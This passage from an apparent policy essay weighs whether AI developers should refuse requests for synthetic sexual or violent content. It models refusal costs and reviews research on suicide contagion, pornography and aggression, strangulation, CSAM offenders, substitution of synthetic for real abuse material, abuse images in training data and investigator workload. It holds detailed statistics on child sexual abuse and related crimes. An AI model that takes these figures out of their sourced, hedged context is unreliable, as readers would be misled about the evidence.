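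Endörfer discusses an aviation case with the same numbers as the developer's. Ten million people live under flight paths and cannot benefit from flying, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. Endörfer thinks that even ex post contractualists can permit the flights if the injured receive compensation, and argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why an injured farmer should receive more than a payment discounted by how unlikely his injury was. This compromise is hard to apply to diffuse harm because a victim of abuse, unlike a farmer hit by debris from a plane, would usually have no way to show that a particular synthetic image, or any image, led her abuser to act.

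### What a policy of refusal prevents

A developer deciding whether to refuse a category of request has to combine scale, risk and pre-emption. If N is the number of requests the policy covers, p is the chance that one output leads to a serious harm, and s is the share of those harms that would happen anyway because the user gets the content elsewhere, then:

harms prevented by refusal = N × p × (1 − s)

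The table gives three cases, all with invented numbers. In each, the policy covers ten million requests and s is 0.8, meaning four in five of the harms would happen anyway.

| p | Harms if the developer permits everything | Harms that refusal prevents | Requests refused for each harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No harm prevented |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 2 | 5,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 500,000 |

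The last column shows what lawful users lose under the policy. Suppose each of them loses something worth ten minutes of their time. In the middle row, five million users together lose about 95 years for each harm prevented, so someone willing to add up small losses may find it hard to decide whether refusal is justified. In the bottom row, the loss per harm prevented falls to about nine and a half years, and refusal looks much easier to defend. Scanlon would not add up the minutes. Voorhoeve would first ask what the users wanted. A lost joke is probably irrelevant beside a child's abuse, but a survivor who wants help writing about her own abuse has a much stronger claim, and a policy that made an exception for her would meet it.

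The last column is 1 divided by p × (1 − s), so it does not depend on the number of requests. For someone who adds up harms and benefits, a company with ten million requests therefore has no more reason to refuse each one than a company with ten thousand. Scale matters more to an ex post contractualist, because it turns a remote possibility that somebody will suffer into a near certainty.

The value of s matters as much as that of p, and it may differ between users. People who want material badly enough to hurt someone over it may search harder for another source than a novelist would. If s were 0.95, refusal in the middle row would prevent half a harm, or one harm for every twenty million refusals. Many of the novelists would also find another tool, so the refusals would burden them less.

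Pre-emption can also mislead a whole industry. Venkatesh cites Iris Marion Young's account of clothing manufacturers, each of which expects to lose business to a harsher rival if it treats its workers better. Suppose five developers each receive ten million requests with a p of one in a million. Each calculates that refusing alone would prevent two of its ten expected harms, which adds up to ten across the industry. But if all five refused, and only a tenth of the harms still happened through other sources, they would prevent 45 of the 50. This supports a law or a common standard over separate company policies. The argument is weaker for content that people can produce with models on their own computers, because s would stay high even if every company refused.

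None of these calculations can settle a real policy, because nobody has measured p for content that depicts no real person. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, a researcher would have to follow about three million outputs and find that none led to a serious harm. A developer sees the request and the output but rarely what the user does next. Knowing that a user committed a crime wouldn't be enough either, since p should count only the harm that the output added to what that person would have done anyway. p could be negative if synthetic material keeps some people from seeking out real material.

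Two developers could therefore agree on every moral question and still adopt opposite policies, because they guess differently about p and neither has evidence that would show the other to be wrong. One guesses that p is one in 100,000 and expects its refusals to prevent twenty serious harms. The other guesses one in a billion and expects to refuse five billion requests for each harm prevented.

The formula works for harms that happen because one user saw one output, but not for Kernohan's cultural harms, which no single output causes. To estimate those, a researcher would have to compare a society in which a model produced ten million demeaning pictures with the same society without them. The first nine million pictures might make no difference, but the pictures after that might make a considerable difference.

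## Normalization: does exposure change what people accept and do?

Some people think that p, the chance of one output leading to a serious harm, is high enough to justify banning content that depicts no real person. They often appeal to normalization, an argument with four separate steps. Suppose a man watches a lot of pornography in which men slap women. For the argument to hold, he must come to believe that slapping is common or that women expect it, he must come to approve of it, his approval must change what he does, and what he does must injure someone. The process could stop at any step, since many people dislike practices they believe are common, and many approve of things they never do.

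| Step | A study that could test it | What the study could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure changes what people think is normal | Show material to a randomly chosen half of a group, then ask everyone what they think other people do | Whether the belief lasts beyond the laboratory |
| The perceived norm changes attitudes | Tell some people how common a practice really is, then ask everyone whether they approve of it | People who give the answer they think the researcher wants |
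| Attitudes change conduct | Record people's attitudes, then follow them for years | A trait that produces both the attitude and the conduct |
| Conduct produces victims | Count crimes, injuries or deaths | Victims who never report, and any link back to the exposure |

If exposure affects conduct only through three successive steps, and the correlation at each step is a fairly strong 0.3, exposure and conduct will correlate at only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. A researcher would need nearly 11,000 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, so a survey of 2,000 people that finds no correlation doesn't refute normalization. An effect that small may still matter if the audience is huge and the harm is grave.

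### Suicide in the news

The strongest evidence that published material can harm people it does not depict concerns news reports of suicide. Researchers call a rise in suicides after such reports the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel, which reportedly prompted a spate of suicides among young men in Europe. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled studies that counted suicides in a population before and after media reports, with at most two months of follow-up. They found 31 such studies and based their main estimates on the 20 with a moderate risk of bias, because none had a low risk.

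In 14 studies of celebrity suicides, suicides in the general population rose by 13 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 18 per cent) over a typical follow-up of four weeks. In 11 studies of cases where the media reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30 per cent. In a country with 500 suicides a month, a 13 per cent rise would mean about 65 more deaths, which a coroner could not distinguish from the other 500.

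It is easier to infer a cause from research on celebrity suicides than from research on pornography. A celebrity's death happens on a known date that the audience did not choose, whereas people decide for themselves how much pornography to watch. Death registers cover everyone and don't rely on people to report their own behaviour honestly. The effect also comes quickly. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily South Korean records from 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by 16.4 per cent within a day of the reports. People reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own gender, and tended to use the same method. An economic slump that began in the same week would not produce that pattern.

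However, the results varied greatly from study to study, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that researchers had left studies with null results unpublished. Three of the 14 celebrity studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and when the team dropped two of them the estimate fell from 13 to 10 per cent. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports no apparent increase there after Williams's death, although three other studies found an increase elsewhere. The method also can't fully separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the death itself, because some fans would grieve however the newspapers handled it.

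For general reporting on suicide, each additional article was associated with a 0.2 per cent rise in suicides. This was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that there was no apparent association. The result is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems, because the data cannot rule out a real effect of that size, which would raise suicides by about ten per cent over fifty extra articles if it compounded. General reporting also includes stories about people who came through a crisis, which may prevent suicides.

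Even the celebrity findings give only partial support to normalization. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues list it as one of three possible mechanisms, alongside identification with the person who died and information about the method. The larger rise in deaths by the reported method best fits the information mechanism, and someone can learn about a method without coming to see suicide as more acceptable.

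The recommended remedy is guidelines for journalists that allow coverage of suicide but discourage particular ways of reporting it, such as describing the method. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, found that coverage improved in several respects after such guidelines came out, but only three of their 15 studies measured suicides, too few for a firm conclusion. In the Vienna subway, suicides and attempts fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second, after suicide-prevention specialists persuaded newspapers to change their reporting. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports that the numbers stayed low in later years but cautions that the evaluations cannot confirm the cause.

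All of this concerns news of real deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues left out fiction, and Niederkrotenthaler (2021) notes in a review of films and television that researchers have studied them considerably less. Findings on imitation are also less consistent for acts other than suicide. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, calls suicide the best-established imitation effect and describes conflicting findings on mass killings. One team found that they cluster in time, as they would if they were contagious, while another, using a different definition, found no clustering beyond chance.

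### Pornography and sexual aggression

Since the 1970s, researchers have randomly assigned volunteers to watch pornography or something else, then measured their aggression in the laboratory, often by the strength of an electric shock that volunteers believed they were giving someone. Allen, D'Alessio and Brezgel pooled these experiments in 1995 and found that pornography, especially violent pornography, increased aggression, attitudes supporting sexual violence and stated intentions to commit it. But Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley pooled experiments for *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020) and found that the effects on aggressive behaviour were small and not statistically significant for either violent or non-violent material.

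Random assignment addresses the possibility that aggressive men seek out violent pornography. But experimenters usually measure the effect within a week, and giving someone an electric shock in a laboratory is very different from assaulting them. Some experiments suggest that only certain viewers change. In a Danish study from 2013, watching half an hour of pornography increased hostility towards women among participants with disagreeable personalities but not among agreeable ones.

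There is limited evidence on whether pornography changes what people think is normal. *The relationship between pornography use and harmful sexual attitudes and behaviours* (Upton, Hazell and colleagues, 2021), a review for the UK government, describes a study in which men who had recently watched workplace-themed pornography thought the average woman was more likely to have sex with her boss and to enjoy it. The researchers had not assigned anyone to watch it, so men who already believed this may have chosen it. For *Moderating Effects on the Link between Violent Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, de Roos and Ferrando (2025) asked 686 Dutch students how far their friends accepted rape myths, such as the idea that victims provoke their attackers. That comes close to measuring a perceived norm, but a single survey cannot show whether pornography changed it.

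The link between attitudes and conduct looks much stronger than the link between exposure and either. *The Mediating Role of Rape Myths* reports a correlation of 0.48 among male students between beliefs that excuse sexual violence and sexually aggressive behaviour. How often the men watched pornography with human performers had a correlation of only 0.07 with those beliefs and 0.05 with aggression, and neither was statistically significant. Even the 0.48 doesn't establish that the beliefs lead to aggression, because a man who has coerced someone has a motive to adopt beliefs that excuse it.

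The most frequently cited evidence of a link between pornography use and sexual aggression is a 2016 meta-analysis by Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, who pooled 22 self-report studies from seven countries. *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts* gives their overall correlation as 0.28, which means that pornography use accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in aggression. It also reports that the correlation did not differ significantly by study design, whereas *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* describes the link as weaker in longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time.

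Ferguson and Hartley came to a more sceptical conclusion after pooling experiments, surveys and population studies. They found no evidence linking non-violent pornography to sexual aggression, and the evidence from longitudinal studies was particularly weak. Violent pornography was weakly correlated with aggression, but they could not tell whether it made men more aggressive or aggressive men sought it out. Studies that followed more of the field's best practices tended to find smaller effects. Studies with citation bias, which cite mainly work that agrees with them, tended to report larger effects, which suggests that researchers' expectations influenced some of the results. A press release from Hartley's university, UTSA (2020), summed up the findings as "no connection", which overstates them, given the weak correlation for violent material.

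Differences between the men probably explain a good part of the correlation. *The Role of Pornography Use in Intimate Partner Violence in Different-Sex Couples* cites an earlier study which found that sex drive accounted for effects that researchers had credited to pornography. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* (2025) reports a survey of almost 2,000 heterosexual Australian men aged 20 to 45. Men who had watched violent pornography more than a year earlier were over twice as likely as other men to say they had committed sexual violence in the past year. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

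After adjustment, sexual violence was still associated with how often the men watched violent pornography, but not with how often they watched pornography in general. The increase linked to violent pornography was small in absolute terms. Hostility towards women and a detached attitude to sex accounted for a little under half of this link, as one would expect if normalization occurs. These attitudes explained more than half of the link among men with no history of sexual violence, but none of it among men who had been sexually violent before. The men answered all the questions in a single survey and relied on memory for what they had watched, and the researchers make no causal claim.

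Similarly, *From Pornography Consumption to Sexually Violent Practices* reports that permissive sexual attitudes explained about a fifth of the link between pornography use and violent practices during sex. Figures like these would look much the same if people who were already permissive watched more pornography, though they are often read as showing how pornography affects people.

By contrast, the Australian Institute of Criminology reviews population-level studies of the United States, Japan, Hong Kong and the Czech Republic that found recorded sexual violence fell as pornography became more available. It warns that policing, sex education and equality between men and women were also changing. An economic study by Bhuller and colleagues (2013) partly avoided this problem by comparing Norwegian towns that got broadband at different times. Reported rapes and other sex crimes rose where broadband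 arrived. But broadband also gave people new ways to meet strangers, and the researchers could not observe what anyone watched.

Upton and colleagues examined 19 academic papers and found "substantial evidence of an association" between pornography use and harmful attitudes and behaviour towards women, with a stronger association for violent pornography. They say that nobody can claim a direct causal link without a trial in which researchers make people watch pornography and wait to see whether they do harm. That standard is too strict. Researchers learned a good deal about suicide contagion from the timing of celebrity suicides, without a randomized trial. Abrupt changes in access to pornography, such as the age checks that British law began to require in July 2025, could provide a similar test if researchers can tell how many users got round them.

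Estimates in the dispute over violent video games have narrowed. Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) pooled 24 longitudinal studies with more than 17,000 young people and found that playing violent games predicted later physical aggression, with a standardized effect of about 0.08 after adjusting for earlier aggression and other differences. Ferguson's 2015 meta-analysis of 101 studies put the correlation between video games and aggression at 0.06. They disagree mainly about whether an effect of this size matters. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 0.28 for pornography, which comes largely from studies that surveyed people once and would probably shrink too if researchers could make the same adjustments.

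### Strangulation during sex

In February 2025, *Creating a Safer World*, a review by the Conservative peer Baroness Bertin, argued that pornography had normalized strangulation during sex, commonly called "choking" (Bertin, 2025). It recommended that the law explicitly treat pornography showing strangulation as illegal, and by July the government had agreed to criminalize such pornography. Health experts cited in the review say there is no safe way to do it, because it can restrict both blood flow and air. Normalization has a better chance of being shown here than in most cases, because researchers have asked people about the practice itself and not just their attitudes.

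The figure that received the most attention comes from a 2019 survey for BBC Radio 5 Live, in which 38 per cent of UK women aged 18 to 39 said they had experienced choking during consensual sex. The question covered their whole lives, so the figure doesn't measure how common the practice is now, and a single survey cannot show whether it has become more common. The figure also gives no information about what the women or their partners had watched.

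The same survey asked women about several acts together, including slapping and gagging. Of the women who answered, 53 per cent said the acts had been unwanted at least some of the time and 44 per cent said they had never been unwanted. Bertin treats the 44 per cent as showing that nearly half of respondents wanted to be choked, but the women were answering about the whole group of acts, and "never unwanted" is not quite the same as "wanted". Similarly, a survey of 2,049 men found that 71 per cent had slapped, choked, gagged or spat on a partner, but it is impossible to tell from that figure how many had choked anyone.

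A study by Wright, Herbenick and Tokunaga (2021) comes closer to tracing each step of normalization. They found that heterosexual men who watched more pornography had seen more depictions of choking, and that men who had seen more of these depictions were more likely to believe choking was pleasurable and safe, and to choke their partners. Normalization would produce this pattern, and Bertin describes the belief as the reason for the behaviour. But men who already enjoyed choking might both seek out the material and believe the practice was safe. Bertin concedes that many studies in the wider literature are unrepresentative and "do not constitute causal evidence".

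Bertin was much less cautious when she gave evidence to MPs five months later. In the Women and Equalities Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), she called violent pornography "without doubt, a key driver" of rising violence against women and girls. She also said that "38% of women are now strangled in sex", leaving out the age range and presenting a lifetime figure as a current one.

She mentioned an estimate that 88 per cent of pornography shows violence towards women. That number matches a study of 304 scenes from popular DVDs released in 2004 and 2005. The study counted spanking as aggression, and Upton and colleagues caution that it may not reflect what is online. Her own review cites a smaller study of online videos that found visible aggression in 40 per cent of a random sample and 13 per cent of the 70 most watched.

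Bertin also pointed to individual crimes, including the murder of Sarah Everard by a man with a history of viewing violent pornography. Such cases are persuasive but can mislead. Mohiyeddini describes the trial of Andrea Yates, a Texan who drowned her five children in 2001 while seriously mentally ill. An expert witness testified that a television drama had shown a similar killing shortly beforehand, and prosecutors suggested that Yates had copied it. No such episode existed, and an appeal court reversed her conviction. Mohiyeddini argues that the resemblance would have been weak evidence even if the episode had existed, because vulnerable people choose to watch material that matches what is already on their minds.

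It is also unclear who the victims are. A woman whose partner chokes her without asking is plainly a victim. If she asked to be choked and was injured, she has been harmed, but many people who accept Mill's harm principle would not think that harm justifies coercion. We cannot tell from the surveys how many of the 38 per cent are in each position.

### People convicted of possessing abuse images

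Arguments for banning synthetic depictions of minors often rely on research about people convicted of possessing CSAM, especially on how many have also committed contact offences, meaning physical abuse of a victim. Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011) combined the available studies of men convicted of online sexual offences, mostly involving CSAM. In 21 samples with nearly 4,500 men, official records showed an earlier contact offence for about 12 per cent. In six studies that asked the men themselves, 55 per cent admitted one.

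The highest estimate comes from 155 men in a treatment programme at a federal prison in Butner, North Carolina. Bourke and Hernandez (2009) reported that on arrival, records showed contact offences for 26 per cent of the men, but by the end of treatment 85 per cent had admitted at least one. Records miss a great deal of abuse, since many children never tell anyone. But the men had volunteered for a programme that encouraged disclosure, and critics suspect some confessed to more than they had done. Men who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

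The US Sentencing Commission, which advises federal courts on punishment, reported in 2012 that about 35 per cent of federal offenders convicted of possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images, but not of producing them, had a known history of other sexual offending. In its 2021 report the figure was 48 per cent. The Commission's definition of sexual offending includes more than physical abuse, and the rise may partly reflect which cases prosecutors chose to bring, so it doesn't show that viewers had become more dangerous. Police work can also inflate these figures, because officers find some offenders' images only after arresting them for abusing a child.

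Far fewer are known to reoffend after being caught. Seto and colleagues found that 2 per cent committed a new contact offence during follow-ups of one and a half to six years, and 3.4 per cent committed a new offence involving images. The Commission's 2021 report found that 4.3 per cent of offenders released in 2015 were arrested for a sex offence within three years. These figures are minimums, because records miss some new offences just as they miss some past abuse.

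Percentages of this kind don't measure how viewing affects people. A sexual interest in children could lead a man both to look at images and to abuse a child, and the abuse may come first. To estimate the effect of the images, researchers would need to know how many of the same men would have abused a child without them. The studies do give police good reason to check whether a man found with CSAM has access to children.

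### Synthetic and fictional material

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether viewing AI-generated sexual material, of minors or adults, makes people more likely to abuse anyone. No lawful experiment could show volunteers sexual depictions of minors. The nearest studies concern adult material, and *The Mediating Role of Rape Myths* is a survey of students about drawn pornography, so it can only show correlations.

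Bertin looked for evidence on whether legal pornography in which adults play the part of children could encourage an interest in CSAM. She found little beyond the concerns of police and child-protection workers, but still recommended prohibiting material likely to have that effect, in line with the rules for DVDs. A legislator might reasonably act on such concerns when the possible harm is so serious. But a decision made under this uncertainty needs a different defence from one based on evidence that the material causes abuse.

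Photorealistic AI images may influence people more than drawings do because, according to the theory behind *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts*, people are more likely to copy what they see if they think it is realistic. Researchers could lawfully test part of this by showing adults the same legal material, telling only some of them that the performers were artificial, and asking everyone how common they thought the behaviour was. This would show whether knowing that an image is synthetic weakens its effect on what people think is normal, but not whether anyone would act differently as a result.

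Bertin wants police to record what people arrested for sexual violence have been watching. If those records noted which images were synthetic, they would be more useful than anything now available. But they would cover only people who had been arrested, so researchers still could not estimate p without comparable information about viewers who never hurt anyone.

Developers usually refuse sexual depictions of invented minors while allowing violent fiction, and the available evidence does not explain the difference. Researchers have measured a small effect for violent games but have no estimate for wholly synthetic sexual depictions. A developer who defends the difference therefore has to rely on the seriousness of the possible harm, the burden on police, or the view that the depiction is wrong in itself.

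## Demand: does synthetic material replace real abuse or feed it?

People who want to ban sexual images of invented minors also argue that the images increase demand for recordings of real abuse. This differs from the normalization argument, because someone can want something without thinking it acceptable. Some opponents of a ban argue the opposite, that people who can get synthetic material will not seek out real recordings. Both sides start from an older argument about why the law punishes people who only buy or keep recordings made by others.

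### The market for real recordings

Making a real recording requires abusing a child, so anyone who pays for one gives somebody a reason to abuse another child. The US Supreme Court has relied on this argument twice, according to law.co's text of *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court reasoned that selling and advertising the recordings gave people an economic motive to produce them. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let Ohio punish a man for keeping four photographs at home, because the state could reasonably expect a ban on possession to reduce demand and therefore production.

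The argument works best where a particular payment causes particular abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where US companies must by law report suspected abuse. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes buyers who first pay a child to send sexual images and later pay to abuse the child in person.

The argument is weaker for old recordings that people copy for free. NCMEC found that only 48 per cent of the images companies reported in 2025 were unique, and pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years. Downloading another copy probably doesn't cause new abuse, although free viewers may still encourage producers who want attention or hope to trade for other people's recordings. The download still harms the child in the pictures because, as the Court said in *Ferber*, circulating a record of the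 abuse makes the injury worse. This second reason for banning possession concerns a particular victim and would hold even if the ban didn't affect the market.

Neither reason applies directly to an image of an invented child. The image doesn't record anyone's abuse, and buying it doesn't pay anyone to abuse a child. It can affect the market for real recordings only through demand, which it could raise or lower. When the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images in 2002, it suggested that few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children if artificial images would do.

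### A model with two goods

Economists call two goods substitutes if people buy less of one when the other gets cheaper, as with butter and margarine, and complements if people buy more, as with printers and ink. For abuse material, the price includes any money paid, the time it takes to find the material, and the risk of arrest.

Synthetic material can be a substitute for some people and a complement for others. Let N be the number of people who already seek real recordings, and d the share of them who stop once they can get synthetic material. Let M be the number of people whom synthetic material attracts and who would not otherwise have sought either kind, and g the share of them who go on to seek real recordings. Then:

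change in the number seeking real recordings = M × g − N × d

The table uses invented numbers. In each row, 100,000 people already seek real recordings, a fifth of them switch to synthetic material, and synthetic material attracts 400,000 new users.

| Share of new users who go on to real recordings (g) | People who start seeking real recordings | People who stop | Change in demand |
|---|---|---|---|
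| 2% | 8,000 | 20,000 | Falls by 12,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 20,000 | None |
| 10% | 40,000 | 20,000 | Rises by 20,000 |

Demand for real recordings can rise even if very few of the new users ever look for one. If there were four million new users instead of 400,000, demand would rise if more than one in 200 of them did. So a man may truthfully say that synthetic images keep him away from real ones even if they raise demand overall, and an offender may have begun with synthetic images even if they lower it.

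Nobody has measured M, d or g for AI-generated material, and even N is uncertain. *Adolescents in the Dunkelfeld*, a study of minors who seek help because they use CSAM, collects surveys of adults. In a representative Czech survey of 10,044 people, 3.1 per cent of men said they had viewed material involving prepubescent children in the past six months. In a German survey of 8,718 men, 1.7 per cent said they had viewed CSAM. The figure was 13.5 per cent in an anonymous online survey of 5,512 English-speaking adults. The surveys used different questions and recruitment methods, so much of the gap may have nothing to do with how many people view the material.

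The law also affects the numbers in the model. If a state punishes synthetic and real material equally, people who already seek real recordings have little legal reason to switch, so d stays low. If it tolerates synthetic material, more of them may switch, but more new users may also arrive. Synthetic images could also make real recordings less risky to own, if police can't tell the two apart or an offender persuades a jury that his real recordings are artificial. The lower risk would raise demand for real recordings, even if no viewer's tastes changed.

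Abuse also may not rise in proportion to the number of people seeking real recordings. If the extra 20,000 people in the bottom row all downloaded old recordings for free, they would further harm the children shown but might cause few new recordings. The model omits unrecorded abuse, which synthetic images might encourage or prevent without changing the market. That effect belongs in p, the chance that one output leads to a serious harm.

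### What would tell substitution from stimulation

The most useful evidence would come from an abrupt change in access. If people obeyed a ban on synthetic material, new recordings of real abuse should increase under substitution and decrease under stimulation. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, a review of the charity's 2025 data, notes that some EU member states have not made AI-generated abuse images illegal, and it supports a proposed directive that would. If countries change their laws in different years, researchers could compare them as Bhuller and colleagues compared Norwegian towns that got broadband at different times.

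To test whether synthetic material replaces real abuse or feeds it, researchers would have to count real recordings that investigators had never seen before, since most of those in circulation are old copies. If analysts mistake synthetic images for photographs, a large increase in synthetic images will look like a rise in new abuse, wrongly suggesting that synthetic material feeds real abuse.

Researchers could also ask people which of the two kinds of material they used first. The files on an arrested man's computer may show this, but police arrest many of these men because they have real recordings. A sample of such men includes those who moved from synthetic to real material but nobody who used only synthetic material, so g would look close to 100 per cent. Repeated anonymous surveys of people who use only synthetic material would give a better estimate, though some would lie and others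 would drop out.

### The Czech evidence

The evidence people most often cite for substitution comes from countries where pornography quickly became widely available. Communist Czechoslovakia banned all pornography, and the ban effectively ended with the regime in late 1989. From then until at least 2007, Czech law did not punish possession of sexual images of children. Milton Diamond, Eva Jozifkova and Petr Weiss (2010) compared Czech police records before and after the change.

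Reports of child sexual abuse dropped markedly right after 1989, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then declined again. Reported rapes rose briefly before returning to between 500 and 750 a year, although the number of men aged 15 to 64 grew by half a million between 1971 and 2007. Robberies, assaults and non-sexual murders increased, so crime in general was not falling. Diamond and colleagues concluded that pornography, including sexual images of children, serves as a substitute for abuse. They opposed using real children to make such images but suggested artificial ones might serve the same purpose.

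Reports of child sexual abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, for unknown reasons. The researchers compared the average yearly number of reports before 1990 with the average afterwards and got a t-statistic of 6.7 (a t-statistic measures how clearly two averages differ). If reports had instead fallen by the same number every year from 1974 to 2007, with no change in 1989, the same test would have given about 9.7. The result therefore can't distinguish an effect of pornography from the continuation of an old trend. The researchers also found a correlation of −0.79 between the number of men and the number of child abuse reports, but this doesn't show that having more men in a country protects children.

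The sudden drop after 1989 is better evidence, but it came during a revolution, which could have changed how many people went to the police and how carefully the police kept records. Diamond and colleagues attribute part of the later rise to false accusations in custody and property disputes, and the peaks of the late 1990s to a government effort against child prostitution. If changes like these can explain a rise in reports, they might explain a fall too. One peak came in 1995, when the country's leading publisher of pornographic magazines sold more than four million copies.

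National totals also do not show who viewed what. *Problems with aggregate data and the importance of individual differences* (Kingston and Malamuth, 2011) criticized the Czech study on this ground and argued that pornography does affect the attitudes and behaviour of certain people. If pornography made one man in a thousand more dangerous and slightly calmed the rest, the total could fall while some children suffered abuse that would not otherwise have happened. The findings in *How Much Child Sexual Abuse Is "Below the Surface"* (2013) fit this possibility. Research had not shown that the internet raised rates of child sexual abuse, but pornography did seem to increase the risk of offending among men already at high risk.

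Studies of internet access don't agree either. Todd Kendall found that reported rape fell in the United States as access spread but other crimes did not, whereas Bhuller and colleagues found that reported sex crimes rose in Norway. The national figures make it unlikely that pornography greatly increased sexual crime everywhere it became available. They are much weaker evidence about synthetic images of minors, because the Czech material included recordings of real children and the researchers had no data on how many people used it. The claim that synthetic images encourage abuse is no better supported. The IWF states that viewing AI-generated abuse images can increase the risk that a person goes on to abuse a child, but cites no study.

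### Abuse images in training data

Synthetic material can also harm real children without affecting demand. Developers train image models on pictures from the web, some of which show real abuse. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of links to nearly six billion captioned images. The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries, and outside checks confirmed roughly a thousand of them. Developers had already used the list to train popular image models. Thiel thought the abuse images had probably influenced what the models could produce, though not necessarily by much, and was particularly concerned about victims whose pictures appeared repeatedly.

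LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, took it down. In August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 links that it had matched to records from child-protection organizations. At about the same time, the company Runway withdrew an older image model trained on LAION data, calling this a planned retirement. Neither step affected copies of such models that people had already downloaded.

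Developers that check their training data now report alarming numbers too. Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items before training its models, removed 1,098,047 that its software flagged as possible CSAM, and reported them all to NCMEC in 2025. In 2024, Amazon and its subsidiaries had made only 64,195 reports of any kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who directs the CyberTipline, said in an interview that Amazon's reports contained almost no information.

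A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society explained that the surge came from material Amazon had found in its training data, not from offenders producing vast numbers of AI images, as many people had thought. But the commentary was wrong to say that every report concerned known images of real victims. When people at Amazon reviewed the flagged items, they judged 99.6 per cent to be false positives and confirmed only 4,376. Amazon then retracted the other reports.

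### Altered pictures of real children

Altering pictures of real children causes harm much more directly. In *Generative AI (GAI)*, NCMEC says it knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. In Britain, the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) gives figures from Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken offline. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports included an image the child believed was faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These counts cover only children who knew about the image and asked for help.

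NCMEC's reports from companies also mostly concern existing files. More than 182,000 reports in 2025 involved people possessing AI-generated CSAM, making it or trying to make it. In about 175,000 of these, the user had given an AI tool an existing file. In the other 7,000 or so, the company reported only that someone had generated or possessed such material. Some of the existing files may have been synthetic, and companies see only what happens on their own services, so people who make images of invented children on their own computers rarely appear in the figures. Still, most of the reported cases appear very different from the images that the debate concentrates on, which have no real child in them.

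### Investigators' time and the growing counts

Police and analysts may spend time looking for a child who does not exist. Suppose a unit receives 1,000 pictures a year that seem to show unidentified children and has time to investigate 500. If 100 of the pictures are synthetic and nobody can tell which, about 50 of the searches will be for invented children. As a result, 50 real victims will miss out on a search, and nobody will be able to tell which ones, even afterwards.

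How often this happens depends on whether analysts can recognize synthetic images, which the volume of reports doesn't measure. AI-generated images made up about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, but that figure is probably too low. Software can recognize an old recording by its digital fingerprint, whereas a new synthetic image matches nothing on file. Analysts used to spot synthetic images because they looked too polished, but the IWF says this no longer worked in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, of which the companies that sent them in had marked just over 11,000. No agency appears to have published how many hours its officers lose to synthetic images, so the size of this harm is unknown.

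The table gives the latest counts and what each of them includes.

| Count | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| NCMEC reports connected with generative AI, 2025 | 1.5 million | Images, chats and any other activity linked to AI, including 1.1 million reports from Amazon's training data |
| NCMEC reports of people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM, 2025 | Over 182,000 | Mostly cases that began with an existing file |
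| Files that NCMEC staff labelled as AI-generated, 2023 to 2025 | Over 158,000 | Images and videos from the reports it received |
| IWF count of AI-generated images, first half of 2026 | 6,310 | Still images that meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse; no videos |
| Report Remove reports of faked images, first half of 2026 | 420 | Reports from under-18s in the UK; analysts confirmed illegal material in 268 |

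Only the last row consists entirely of reports about real, known children. The other rows mix invented children with real ones. NCMEC's largest figure also still includes the roughly one million reports that Amazon has retracted.

Headlines about growth also need careful reading. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) covers a study by the child-safety research institute Childlight that put the number of reports at 400,000. Those figures match the rise in NCMEC's count from 4,700 reports in 2023 to its 2025 total excluding Amazon's reports. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports only in January 2023 and gave companies a way to flag AI-generated files that October, so some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping.

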